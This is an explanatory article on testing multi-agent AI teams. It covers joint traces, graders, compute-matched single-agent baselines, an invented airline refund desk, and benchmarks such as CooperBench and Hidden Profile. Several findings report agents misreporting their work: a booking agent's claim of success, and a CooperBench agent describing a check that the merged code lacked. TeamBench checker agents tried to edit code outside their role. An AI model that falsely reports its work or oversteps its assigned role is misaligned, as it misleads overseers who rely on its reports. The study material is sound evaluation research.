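# Evaluating multi-agent collaboration and autonomous decisions: test methods, automated checks and human review

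## What is tested when agents work as a team

Multi-agent evaluation means testing groups of AI agents that share a task and make decisions without a person directing each step. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. A multi-agent system, or team, is two or more agents that exchange messages or share a workspace while working on a task. Testing each agent alone is not enough, because a team can fail even when every member does its own part correctly.

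### Agents and teams

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes what happened, and repeats. A model that answers a single prompt is not an agent because it has no such loop. The model does the planning, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as a database query or a payment order and feeds the results back as text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent means testing a model and a harness together. The same model may score differently in another harness.

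Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it, without claiming that anything like human thought lies behind it. "Plan", "decide" and "ask" are best read the same way here.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself how to act. An agent that can search a customer database however it likes but cannot change anything there has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that issues payments by a fixed checklist has little autonomy but a larger action-space. Autonomy also depends on how closely people oversee the agent. At one end of IMDA's scale, a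 person approves every action. At the other, the agent finishes the job alone and someone may audit it afterwards. In between, agents stop for approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

Several agents form a team when one can change what another does or knows, such as through a message or a shared file. Ten copies of a translation agent working on unrelated documents therefore don't qualify. Two copies of one model that pass drafts back and forth do, because each has its own context, the text the model sees when it picks the next action. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) includes separate contexts in its definition. Much of the trouble also starts with these separate contexts, because agents can share what they find only through messages or files, and messages leave things out.

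IMDA still gives reasons to split the work among agents. They can specialise and run in parallel, and each can have its own narrow set of tools and permissions. Narrow permissions may be the best reason when money is involved, since only one agent then needs the power to pay.

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that organisations had many agents but rarely built systems in which they coordinate. Coding tools, in which a lead agent hands sub-tasks to worker agents, were an exception. Some customer-facing systems passed a case from one agent to the next, usually with the whole original request, and often only one agent was active at a time.

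### Four arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts teams by who may message whom. If a company wants four agents to compare hotel prices in four cities, for example, the type of team would depend on which of those agents may message each other.

With independent workers, each agent researches one city and sends its findings to a collecting step without communicating with the other agents. In Kim and colleagues' version, the collecting step only joins the four texts, so if one worker quotes dollars and another euros, the mismatch remains in the result.

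In a team with an orchestrator and workers, a lead agent, the orchestrator, divides the work and assembles the results, and the workers exchange messages only with it. The orchestrator can spot the dollars and send the draft back. But everything passes through it, so it may slow the team down, and Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that it can become a single point of failure.

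Peers have no lead agent. Each can message every other, so the four agents might agree to use euros before they start. However, the number of links grows faster with team size than it does under an orchestrator. An orchestrator with n workers needs n links, while n peers have n(n − 1)/2, or 6 for four agents and 45 for ten.

A mixture keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between workers, say between the two agents whose cities share a booking site.

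Qi and colleagues treat the order of work separately from the links between agents. In sequential work, each agent's output is the next one's input, and in parallel work the agents run side by side. IMDA's list of common patterns (sequential, supervisor and swarm) combines order and links, so the same team can carry different labels in different documents. An evaluator does better to write down the team's actual links and order of work.

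Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. The distinction is useful when reading scores because agents can exchange hundreds of messages and still do the same job twice.

### Runs, traces and graders

A test starts from a task, which has defined inputs and criteria for success. One attempt at the task is a run. Evaluators usually make several runs of each task, because a language model's output varies from one attempt to the next. The trace is the full record of a run: messages, tool calls, results and final state. (Anthropic's words for run and trace are "trial" and "transcript".)

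Evaluators need to check the final state separately from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with the words "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) uses the joint trace as its unit of evaluation, which consists of all the agents' actions and the messages between them. An evaluator who reads each agent's log separately might find that one agent sent a correct summary and another made a reasonable choice, but miss that the summary left out a fact the choice depended on. The framework also names five things that make a run repeatable: the version of the test environment, the task specification, the configuration of the agents, the settings that control how the model selects words, and the random seed.

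A grader turns a trace or a result into a score. It can be code, a model judge (a language model that does the grading) or a person. Code is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it may reject a good solution that its programmer did not foresee. A model judge can grade free text and qualities like tone. It costs more than code, its verdicts vary, and it makes errors, so evaluators have to check it against human labels. People produce these labels, which takes time and money.

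Most real tests combine different kinds of checks. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent handles a refund request. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund was processed and was no more than 100, the agent verified the customer's identity, and the conversation took at most ten turns. A model judge then assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. The evaluator must also decide whether every check has to pass or a weighted total is enough. For refunds, there is a good case for requiring every check on money and identity to pass, because a kind tone should not make up for paying the wrong person.

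### Three objects of evaluation

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a team of three agents: one plans, one executes commands on a computer, and one verifies the output. The team may execute 20 commands, each with a sensible purpose and none an error by itself. The team still spends about three times its budget, because the limit applies to the team as a whole and no agent is responsible for it. A grader that checked only whether each command in the trace was sensible would pass them all.

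Testing whether a team of agents works well involves several questions, and one is how well the agents cooperate. This includes whether information reaches the agent that needs it, whether agents ask when something is missing, and whether they duplicate each other's work. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference. The chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent, but the summary contains no departure city because the contractor never mentioned one. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, but this time it books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A grader that checked only the ticket would detect the failure but not its cause, and would miss the unchecked assumption whenever it happened to be right. Yet according to *When Agents Coordinate*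 (2026), almost all evaluations of agent teams score the output and don't measure coordination.

Decision quality is how well one agent chose at a particular moment, given what it knew or could have looked up. To grade a decision, the evaluator has to examine what was in the agent's context at the time and what other information it could have reached. The result alone is not enough. An agent that approves a claim without checking anything has decided badly, even if the approval turns out to be right. If an agent checks every available record and is fooled by an excellent forgery, it may still have decided well.

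Evaluators also test how the group behaves as a whole, which is where Heng's team went wrong. Some group behaviour is emergent, meaning that nobody specified it and testing each agent alone does not reveal it. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) advise organisations that deploy agent teams to test for emergent behaviour even when each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. Reid and colleagues add that such failures often take time to develop, which is why a question-and-answer test will generally miss them. The evaluator has to run the whole team for many rounds, in the configuration planned for real use. If an odd pattern appears in the traces, the evaluator still has to check whether it is due to chance and, if not, whether it is harmful.

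### An invented example: the airline refund desk

The following example, including its figures and fare rules, is invented. An airline runs a refund desk with three agents. The intake agent reads the passenger's message and opens the booking. The fare-rules agent decides whether the airline owes anything, and how much. The payment agent sends the money and is the only one with permission to do so. The agents work in sequence, but they message each other as peers, since any of them may ask another a question. The desk handles 10,000 requests a month, and a wrong payment can cost up to €500.

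If one in a hundred of the 10,000 monthly requests ended in a wrong payment, there would be 100 wrong payments a month and a loss of at most €50,000. Having a person read every case to prevent this would take about 833 hours a month at five minutes per case, which is roughly full-time work for five or six people.

In one request, a passenger writes that the airline has moved their flight home, that they cannot make the new time, and that they would like a refund. The €420 return ticket cost €210 each way, and the passenger has already taken the outbound flight. The fare is non-refundable unless the airline moves a departure by more than three hours, in which case the passenger gets back the price of any flight not yet taken. The airline moved the flight home by four hours, so the correct refund is €210.

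| Step | In the trace | What the evaluator can test |
|---|---|---|
| The intake agent opens the booking and writes a note for the fare-rules agent | Booking code, ticket price of €420, "schedule change" | Cooperation: does the note contain what the next agent needs? |
| The fare-rules agent asks how far the flight moved, and the intake agent replies | A question and the answer "four hours" | Cooperation: did the agent ask, or assume? |
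| The fare-rules agent applies the exception | The rule it looked up and its ruling | Decision: does the ruling follow from the rule and the facts within reach? |
| The payment agent sends the money | Amount, card, time | Decision: was it right to pay, or should it have stopped for a person? |
| The run ends | The payment ledger and the message to the passenger | Final state: is there exactly one payment, of €210, to the original card? |
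| The month ends | 10,000 traces | Group behaviour: is there a pattern that no single trace shows? |

The desk can get this request wrong without any agent making an obvious blunder. Suppose the fare-rules agent writes "full refund due, schedule change", which is true only of the flight home. The payment agent finds the €420 ticket price in the intake agent's note and refunds all of it. Every statement in the trace is accurate and the fare-rules agent picked the right rule, but the airline has overpaid by €210. In a test, where the evaluator knows the correct amount beforehand, code that compares it with the ledger will catch the error, but only the joint trace explains how it happened.

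A group-level problem would look different. Suppose the airline lets the agents keep a shared file of notes on past cases, and one early note gives the three-hour rule as two hours. In later runs, the agents consult the note instead of the rule and write new notes that agree with it. Each trace looks orderly, with a source for every step. The problem shows up in the refund rate, which rises slowly over several weeks.

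An evaluator of this desk should first check whether it needs three agents at all, or whether one agent with the same budget would do as well. If it does need three, the next step is to build tasks that no agent can solve alone and measure how well the three work together on them. When runs fail, the evaluator looks for the agent and the step that caused the failure, and then assesses individual decisions, including bad ones that happened to turn out well. Repeating the runs, and disturbing them on purpose, gives an idea of how stable all these scores are. It makes sense to do this before looking for emergent behaviour, since a pattern in a handful of runs may be noise. Once the evaluator has corrected automated graders with human labels, they can extend the checks from a few dozen traces to the full 10,000 a month. Some cases will still need a person's decision before the money leaves the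 account, and the evaluator also has to test how many errors those reviewers catch.

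## Comparing the team with a single agent on an equal budget

A team of agents almost always uses more computing than one agent on the same task. Suppose three agents each answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. That takes six calls to the model, while a single agent that answers once needs one. If the team scores higher, the reason may be the discussion or just the extra computing, since a single agent also tends to score higher when it gets several attempts or more room to reason.

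The single-agent baseline is one agent's score on the same tasks as the team, and the comparison is fair only if both had similar budgets. A simple way to use a larger budget on one agent is self-consistency, which means asking it the same question several times, starting afresh each time, and taking the most common answer. The attempts share no information, so any improvement over a single answer comes from the extra computation alone.

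### Six resources and a rule for baselines

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure called Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. It starts with a log of six resources for both the team and the baseline. Two of them are counts of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Resource | What to record |
|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Text the model generates while reasoning, before it answers |
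| Total tokens | Everything the model reads and writes in all calls, including messages between agents |
| Money | The price of all the calls |
| Time | Either the sum of all call times or the wait from start to finish, with a note of which |
| Independent samples | The number of separate attempts that go into the answer |
| Tool and checker calls | Searches, code runs, tests and other outside help |

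Differences in tools are easy to overlook. In one comparison that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked at, the scores were 96.5% and 57.0%, but the two sides did not have the same tools.

Two systems will rarely match on all six resources, so the evaluator picks which ones to match before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to choose those that make the team look best. The evaluator can claim a gain from cooperation only if the team beats a baseline that used at least as much of the matched resources. A baseline that used no more of them than the team and did at least as well is enough to rule out a gain.

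If a team uses 60,000 tokens per task and beats a single agent that used 10,000, the result doesn't show whether the team would win on an equal budget, because the single agent might have caught up with another 50,000 tokens. If the single agent needs only 10,000 tokens to tie with the team, no equal-budget test is needed to conclude that the team has no advantage.

### An equal-token baseline

How many samples does one agent need to use as many tokens as a team? Take K agents that answer in T rounds, where each agent reads the others' latest answers before it answers again. If the prompt has c tokens and an answer has ℓ tokens, one independent sample costs c + ℓ. The team makes KT calls, which cost KT(c + ℓ). From the second round on, each agent also reads K − 1 answers of ℓ tokens each, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples,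 k:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ)

The ratio r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. For three agents, two rounds and a prompt as long as the answer, r is 0.5 and k = 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 9. Three samples, one for each member of the team, would give the single agent only a third of the team's tokens. To match five agents in three rounds at the same r, the single agent needs 35 samples. The number rises faster if every agent rereads the whole discussion in each round.

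The formula assumes that each agent makes one call per round. Agents that use tools make a varying number of calls, since one refund request may need two database lookups and the next seven. For these agents, it is better to add up the team's tokens from the traces and divide by the average for a single-agent run.

Voting also needs care when agents take actions. On the refund desk, the nine attempts would have to run in a test copy of the booking system to avoid issuing nine payments, and the vote would be on the amount owed. Voting doesn't work for free text such as the message to the passenger, because no two attempts will be identical. For such tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests using one more model call to read all the attempts and write the final version, again with as many tokens as the team.

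Now suppose the refund desk's three agents discuss each ruling in two rounds, and the evaluator gets these invented results:

| System | Correct rulings |
|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 70% |
| One agent, vote over nine samples | 78% |
| Team of three | 76% |

The team seems to gain 6 points over the single answer, but the extra computing accounts for +8 points and coordination for −2. The −2 may understate the team's disadvantage, because a single agent might have found a better use for the tokens than voting, such as one longer chain of reasoning. However, a 2-point gap could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 3 points with 200 test requests and a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' results. The evaluator could say that there is no sign of a gain from coordination, but not that coordination did harm.

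Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the same split with real data from *Debate or vote*, a 2025 paper by Choi, Zhu and Li. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. Five agents that debated for two rounds reached 71.5%, but a vote over the answers the same agents gave before debating reached 74.7%. The debate starts by generating those answers, so the vote cannot have used more compute, yet the debate scored about 3 points lower.

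### What happens to published gains

For the PACE audit, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the tables of nine published studies covering 516 team configurations. Five of the studies had compared their teams with both a single answer and repeated sampling. The team beat the single answer in 123 of those comparisons, but 53 of these gains disappeared when the baseline was repeated sampling. Most of the 53 had been within statistical noise to begin with. The other 70 gains remained, though some sampled baselines may still have used fewer tokens than the team.

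The rule for baselines gives similar results when applied to all 516 configurations. In 356 of them, a baseline that used no more resources than the team did at least as well. In 51, the team beat a baseline that used at least as many resources. The other 109 were undetermined.

The audit suggests that the choice of baseline often decides the result. Its numbers don't measure how often teams fail in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits from the start and one paper supplied 180 of the configurations.

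Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent samples scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is within noise, but all five debating agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, while five independent samples did so for only 2.4%. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

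Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead gave single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens. On questions that required connecting several facts, single agents from three model families did as well as teams or better. They explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. A message based on some evidence can lose information from it but can't add any, so an agent that reads another agent's summary is at best as well informed as one that reads the original.

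This argument applies when one agent could see everything, so it doesn't cover split information, where each agent holds facts that the others lack. It also doesn't rule out two other ways a team might gain that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists: an outside checker that filters out bad changes, and a mix of models that make different mistakes. An evaluator who tests a team with a checker should give the same checker to the single agent.

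### The 260-configuration study

Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, but Kim and colleagues tested agents that have to use tools over many steps. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a single agent and in the four kinds of team described earlier. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 before the runs on the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations instead of 270.

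Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools and prompts. They also capped the total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. The budgets matched fairly loosely, because they were equal on average but not in every run.

The best result came from financial analysis, where teams with an orchestrator averaged 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, a gain of 28 percentage points (80.8% in relative terms). The worst came from Minecraft planning, where independent workers scored 17.0% and single agents 56.8%, a loss of 40 points (70.0% in relative terms). Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

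The traces suggest why the two tasks differ so much. A question about a merger splits into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three agents can research at the same time. To craft an item in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which all three could already see, and the third did the only step that mattered. A refund request looks more like the crafting task, since the ruling depends on the booking and the payment depends on the ruling.

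Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates the success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. In this formula, extra agents help slightly on average, but less so the better a single agent already does. The benefit falls to zero where the single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, and above that point adding agents should lower the score. The title of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), refers to this finding.

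### Overhead, efficiency and error amplification

The study also defines measures that an evaluator can compute for any team. Overhead is the percentage of extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and teams with an orchestrator averaged 27.7, so the overhead is (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2, or 285%. Efficiency is the team's success rate divided by the ratio of its turns to the single agent's. For the same teams, that is 0.463/3.85, or 0.120.

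| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns | Overhead | Efficiency | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 0.466 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 0.234 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.132 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 0.120 | 4.4 |
| Mixture | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 0.074 | 5.1 |

Error amplification has two versions that are easy to confuse. The task-level version is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates in the table give slightly lower values, from 0.98 to 1.18. The trace-level version uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figures of 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator are trace-level estimates.

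Independent workers can't fail 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents already fail 53.4% of the time and a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. The trace-level figures are also hard to reconcile with the study's error categories, in which independent workers have no coordination failures. Kim and colleagues averaged these figures for each arrangement and applied the averages to all six benchmarks. For a decision about a particular system, the task-level ratio is easier to compute and interpret.

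### How far the 45% ceiling holds

The regression explains a modest share of the variation between configurations, with an R² of 0.373 on configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler formula that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add little.

Kim and colleagues report that the regression correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. They also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research. The regression predicted that the mixture would do best for all three, but an orchestrator or peers did better each time.

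Giving the ceiling as a single number makes it look more certain than it is. Results from the same benchmark resemble each other, so 260 configurations provide less evidence than 260 unrelated ones would. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the term that makes extra agents less useful when the single agent is already strong was no longer statistically significant (the p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105). The finding that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well still held, but it is unsurprising and doesn't imply a ceiling.

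Two of the benchmarks, software repair and command-line tasks, had only 20 tasks each, so one task is worth 5 percentage points and the margin of error for a typical score is about 20 points either way. The strongest models in the main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their developers have since released better ones.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran a newer test on customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with a language model playing the customer. Their team of agents resembled the refund desk. An orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six models, and 13 combinations of model and company passed their main technical checks.

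The single agent ran first, without a limit, and the team was then limited to four times the tokens of a fairly token-heavy single-agent conversation. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations and tied in the other. In two combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so by the 45% rule the team should have gained, but it lost by 13 and 22 points. Without any limit, one of these teams matched the single agent but used 5.5 times the tokens, and the other still lost by 10 points. The 45% rule was right about the direction in the ten combinations where the single agent scored clearly above 45%, but always choosing the single agent would have been right in those cases too.

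However, the team's orchestrator in this test planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi's fix raised the share to 13 out of 18 in a small trial, but they did not repeat the full experiment with it. A better-built team might lose by less, or not at all. The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. With a different model in that role, the combination that had tied showed a 10-point gain for the team.

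In a pilot by Yang and Shi, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. If they had matched total tokens, the team would have used most of its budget rereading the same instructions, so they matched written tokens instead. The PACE formula counts both read and written tokens. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator makes it in advance and also reports the other count.

Plotting a team's gain over a single agent against the single agent's score can show a false trend. If luck raises the single agent's score, it lowers the team's measured gain by the same amount. The gain then appears to shrink as the single agent gets better, even if the two are unrelated. Using separate single-agent runs for the two axes avoids this.

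### When a team is still worth having

A team can be the better choice without being more accurate, for example because it is faster. If four sources take two minutes each to read, a single agent needs eight minutes, while four agents and a one-minute merging step need three. This only works when the parts don't depend on each other. The organisers' review of an industrial-maintenance competition, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), found that the multi-agent tasks took the longest despite using a moderate number of tokens. The single-agent tasks were of a different kind, so the result isn't a fair comparison of the two designs, but it shows why evaluators should measure time directly. In software, splitting the work can also lower quality, as Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports for pairs of coding models.

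Some tasks have too much material for one agent. A model can take in only so much text, and in Kim and colleagues' setup the software cut an agent's history when it grew too long. An agent that has to read hundreds of contracts may lose the early ones before it reaches the last. Several agents can each read a share and pass on what matters, though they may leave something out. The fair baseline is a single agent that can take notes and search them, since people would build it that way in practice.

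For the refund desk, the best argument for a team is still separate permissions, because the agent that reads passengers' messages, including attempts to trick it, can't issue payments. But a single agent could also work without the power to pay, by preparing the whole case and handing it to ordinary software that pays only if the amount and the card match the booking. An evaluator should include this design in the comparison.

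If the team is used for speed or permissions, it can be slightly less accurate than the single agent. The evaluator should decide before the test how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable. The airline might accept a drop of one percentage point, for example, but it would need far more than 200 test requests to detect a difference that small.

The decision should also take price into account. In Yang and Shi's test, the team cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much as the single agent. If one agent handled a request for €0.10, the desk's 10,000 requests would cost €1,000 a month, and a team at three times the price would cost €3,000. The extra €2,000 would be worth it if the team prevented at least four wrong payments of €500 each month. Yang and Shi found no clear evidence that teams prevent such errors. Single agents made a wrong change to a record in 55 of 1,950 conversations and teams in 43, a difference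 that could be due to chance. The teams also failed more often to make a needed change, so on the refund desk some passengers who are owed money might not get it.

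## Building tasks that require cooperation

A test can measure cooperation only if the agents need each other to complete its tasks. In many of the comparisons above, one agent could have seen all the material and done all the work, so a team could do well even if its members ignored each other.

An evaluator can make a task require cooperation by splitting the information among the agents, or by giving them parts that have to fit together, as when one agent writes a form and another builds the database that stores the answers. The evaluator can also make the agents depend on a shared resource, such as a budget or a file they all have to edit.

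Tasks can also require cooperation by splitting authority among agents. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) contains 250 scenarios, built from software problems, in which four or five agents act for different people. Each agent holds part of the evidence, the tools and the power to approve a change. The agents completed the workflow far more often than their code fixed the problem, so an evaluator who scored only the workflow would overrate them.

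Permissions are a safer way to separate agents' roles than instructions. *TeamBench* (2026) compared the two and found similar pass rates, but when only the prompt assigned the roles, the agents that were supposed to check the code tried to edit it 3.6 times as often. If a checker can rewrite the work, the task may turn into a single-agent task without anyone noticing.

### When messages can add information

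Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a precise condition for when discussion can add evidence. Let Y be the correct answer, S the material that every agent sees, and X₁ to X_K the private material of K agents. H is the full record of their messages. The mutual information I(Y; X | S) is the amount, in bits, that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows S. The proposition is:

If I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0.

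If the agents' private material adds nothing to what they all know, their messages can't add anything either. This follows from the data processing inequality, which came up earlier as an argument for single agents.

The proposition assumes a reader who draws every conclusion the shared material allows. Real models miss some of those conclusions, and they may find a better answer when given more time to think, with or without a discussion. A gain on a task with shared evidence can therefore be real even though it can't come from pooling facts.

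The condition applies to all the private information taken together. Suppose three agents each hold a random bit, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows only its own bit has a 50% chance of being right. Two agents that share their bits still have a 50% chance, because the third bit can flip the answer. With all three bits, the answer is certain. An evaluator who tested each bit separately would find that none improves the odds, and would wrongly conclude that the agents have nothing useful to tell each other.

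Splitting information between agents lets them gain from cooperating, but they still have to mention their facts, and someone has to combine them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a Hidden Profile task, where the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. Six more criteria favoured the right candidate, but each agent saw only two of those.

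| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Random choice among four | 25.0% |
| Five agents that receive messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% |
| Five agents that discuss the question | 18.2% |
| Vote of five agents without discussion | 7.7% |

The discussion did worse than a random choice would have, and worse than a placebo in which the agents received messages unrelated to the question. It would seem to help a lot if the vote were the only comparison. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of the questions. When an agent and its four peers all named the decoy, the agent dropped that answer 4.4% of the time in a real discussion and 63.0% of the time under the placebo. Agreement seems to have kept the agents from correcting their mistake.

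These results come from one small model, and stronger models may share their facts more readily. In a 50-question trial, a somewhat larger reasoning model answered every question correctly with the full evidence and none with split evidence. Private reasoning made up 94% of the text it wrote.

### Designing the split

The coordination gap is the success rate of one agent doing all the work minus that of a team sharing it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured it for pairs of agents on 32 tasks, which had to meet four requirements:

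- One agent with all the information solves the task nearly always. Otherwise the gap mixes poor cooperation with poor ability.
- Neither agent's share is enough to find the answer.
- A program can compute the correct answer and score partial success.
- The agents can describe the same content in different ways, so they have to agree on terms.

In a route-finding task, one agent may count rows from the top of the map and the other from the bottom. The agents have to resolve this difference as part of the test, but graders shouldn't penalise a correct route for its notation, so they try all sixteen combinations of starting corner, direction and axis order.

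Sun and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 50 runs per task. The single agent got one chance to revise its answer, since the paired agents could correct each other over several messages. The weakest models succeeded roughly half as often in pairs as they did alone. Every model's success fell most on spatial tasks and least on puzzles with constraints, so the gap between solo and paired performance on one kind of task may not hold for another.

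In Sun and colleagues' design, the single agent receives the merged information, so it never has to combine two partial views. An evaluator can add a run in which one agent gets both views unmerged. If that agent also fails, the difficulty is in combining the material rather than in communication.

A split-information task for the refund desk could divide the facts among three agents. Only the intake agent can see that the airline moved the flight home by four hours and that the unused flight cost €210. Only the fare-rules agent can see how long a delay this fare requires for a refund, which varies between test fares. Only the payment agent can see that the airline already returned €50 on this ticket. The correct payment is €160. If the payment agent never mentions the €50, the others will settle on €210.

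The evaluator also has to vary the facts across test tickets. If only one ticket in twenty had an earlier refund, a team that never asked about refunds would still get the other nineteen right. If about half the tickets had one, an agent that always assumed the same answer would be wrong on about half of them.

### CooperBench and conflicting edits

Two programmers can each write good code and still break the program when they combine it. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 652 tasks around this problem in *CooperBench*. They started from 12 open-source projects in four programming languages and wrote groups of small features that could be added to the same version of a project. Any two features from a group make a task, so a group of six yields 15 tasks.

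Each agent gets one feature and can't see the other's description. The agents work on separate copies of the code, can message each other at any time, and can take up to 100 actions each. An average feature changes about 52 lines, and in 77.3% of the tasks the two reference solutions make conflicting code changes. For each group of features, Khatua and colleagues also wrote a joint reference solution that contains all the features and passes all their tests, which shows that the features are compatible.

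To score a pair of agents, software first merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as different indentation. The pair fails if the merge fails; otherwise, the merged program has to pass the tests for both features. The agents may change the division of work they were given, since only the merged program is tested. In the solo condition, one agent implements both features.

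| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 of 652 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the first two rows as about 25% success for pairs, roughly half the solo rate. The drop from solo to pair was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. It was smaller on hard tasks partly because they rated a task as hard when few single agents solved it, so pairs could not score much lower.

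In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, teams of two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, teams of three 46.5% and teams of four 30.0%. Coordination may not explain all of this drop. If each extra agent brings an extra feature that also has to pass, and features pass independently, success would fall from 68.6% with two agents to about 57% with three and 47% with four. The measured rates are lower than this, but the tasks came from only three groups. The drop was much smaller in *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of physical task planning, where average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four and the strongest models stayed fairly stable.

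### Why messages did not help

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages. With an ordinary merge and no clean-up, GPT-5 pairs scored 13.9% without messages and 20.4% with them. After clean-up, they scored 27.9% in both cases. Averaged over the five models, the final scores were 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them.

Messages reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not raise success, partly because the scoring rule let clean-up software fix many of the conflicts that messages would have prevented. With a stricter merge, the same GPT-5 messages would have looked useful.

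The agents mostly discussed where to edit and said little about what the code should do. In one task, both had to extend a function that groups items in a list. One was adding an option, required to be off by default, that treats upper and lower case as different. They exchanged more than 3,000 words in ten messages, largely about line numbers and files. The second agent then reported that the option was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

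To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed traces and assigned them to three groups:

- In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One reported that it had added a check at certain lines, but the merged program did not contain it.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because an agent never answered a direct question.

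These percentages come from people's judgement of 50 cases, so they are rough. The difference between 32% and 26% is only three traces.

A low score for pairs could also mean that the agents can't program well enough. In the conference version of October 2026, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks where each agent could implement its own feature alone, and the best models still failed about half the time when working in pairs. The tasks remain workable when split, since pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten under the same coordination constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents.

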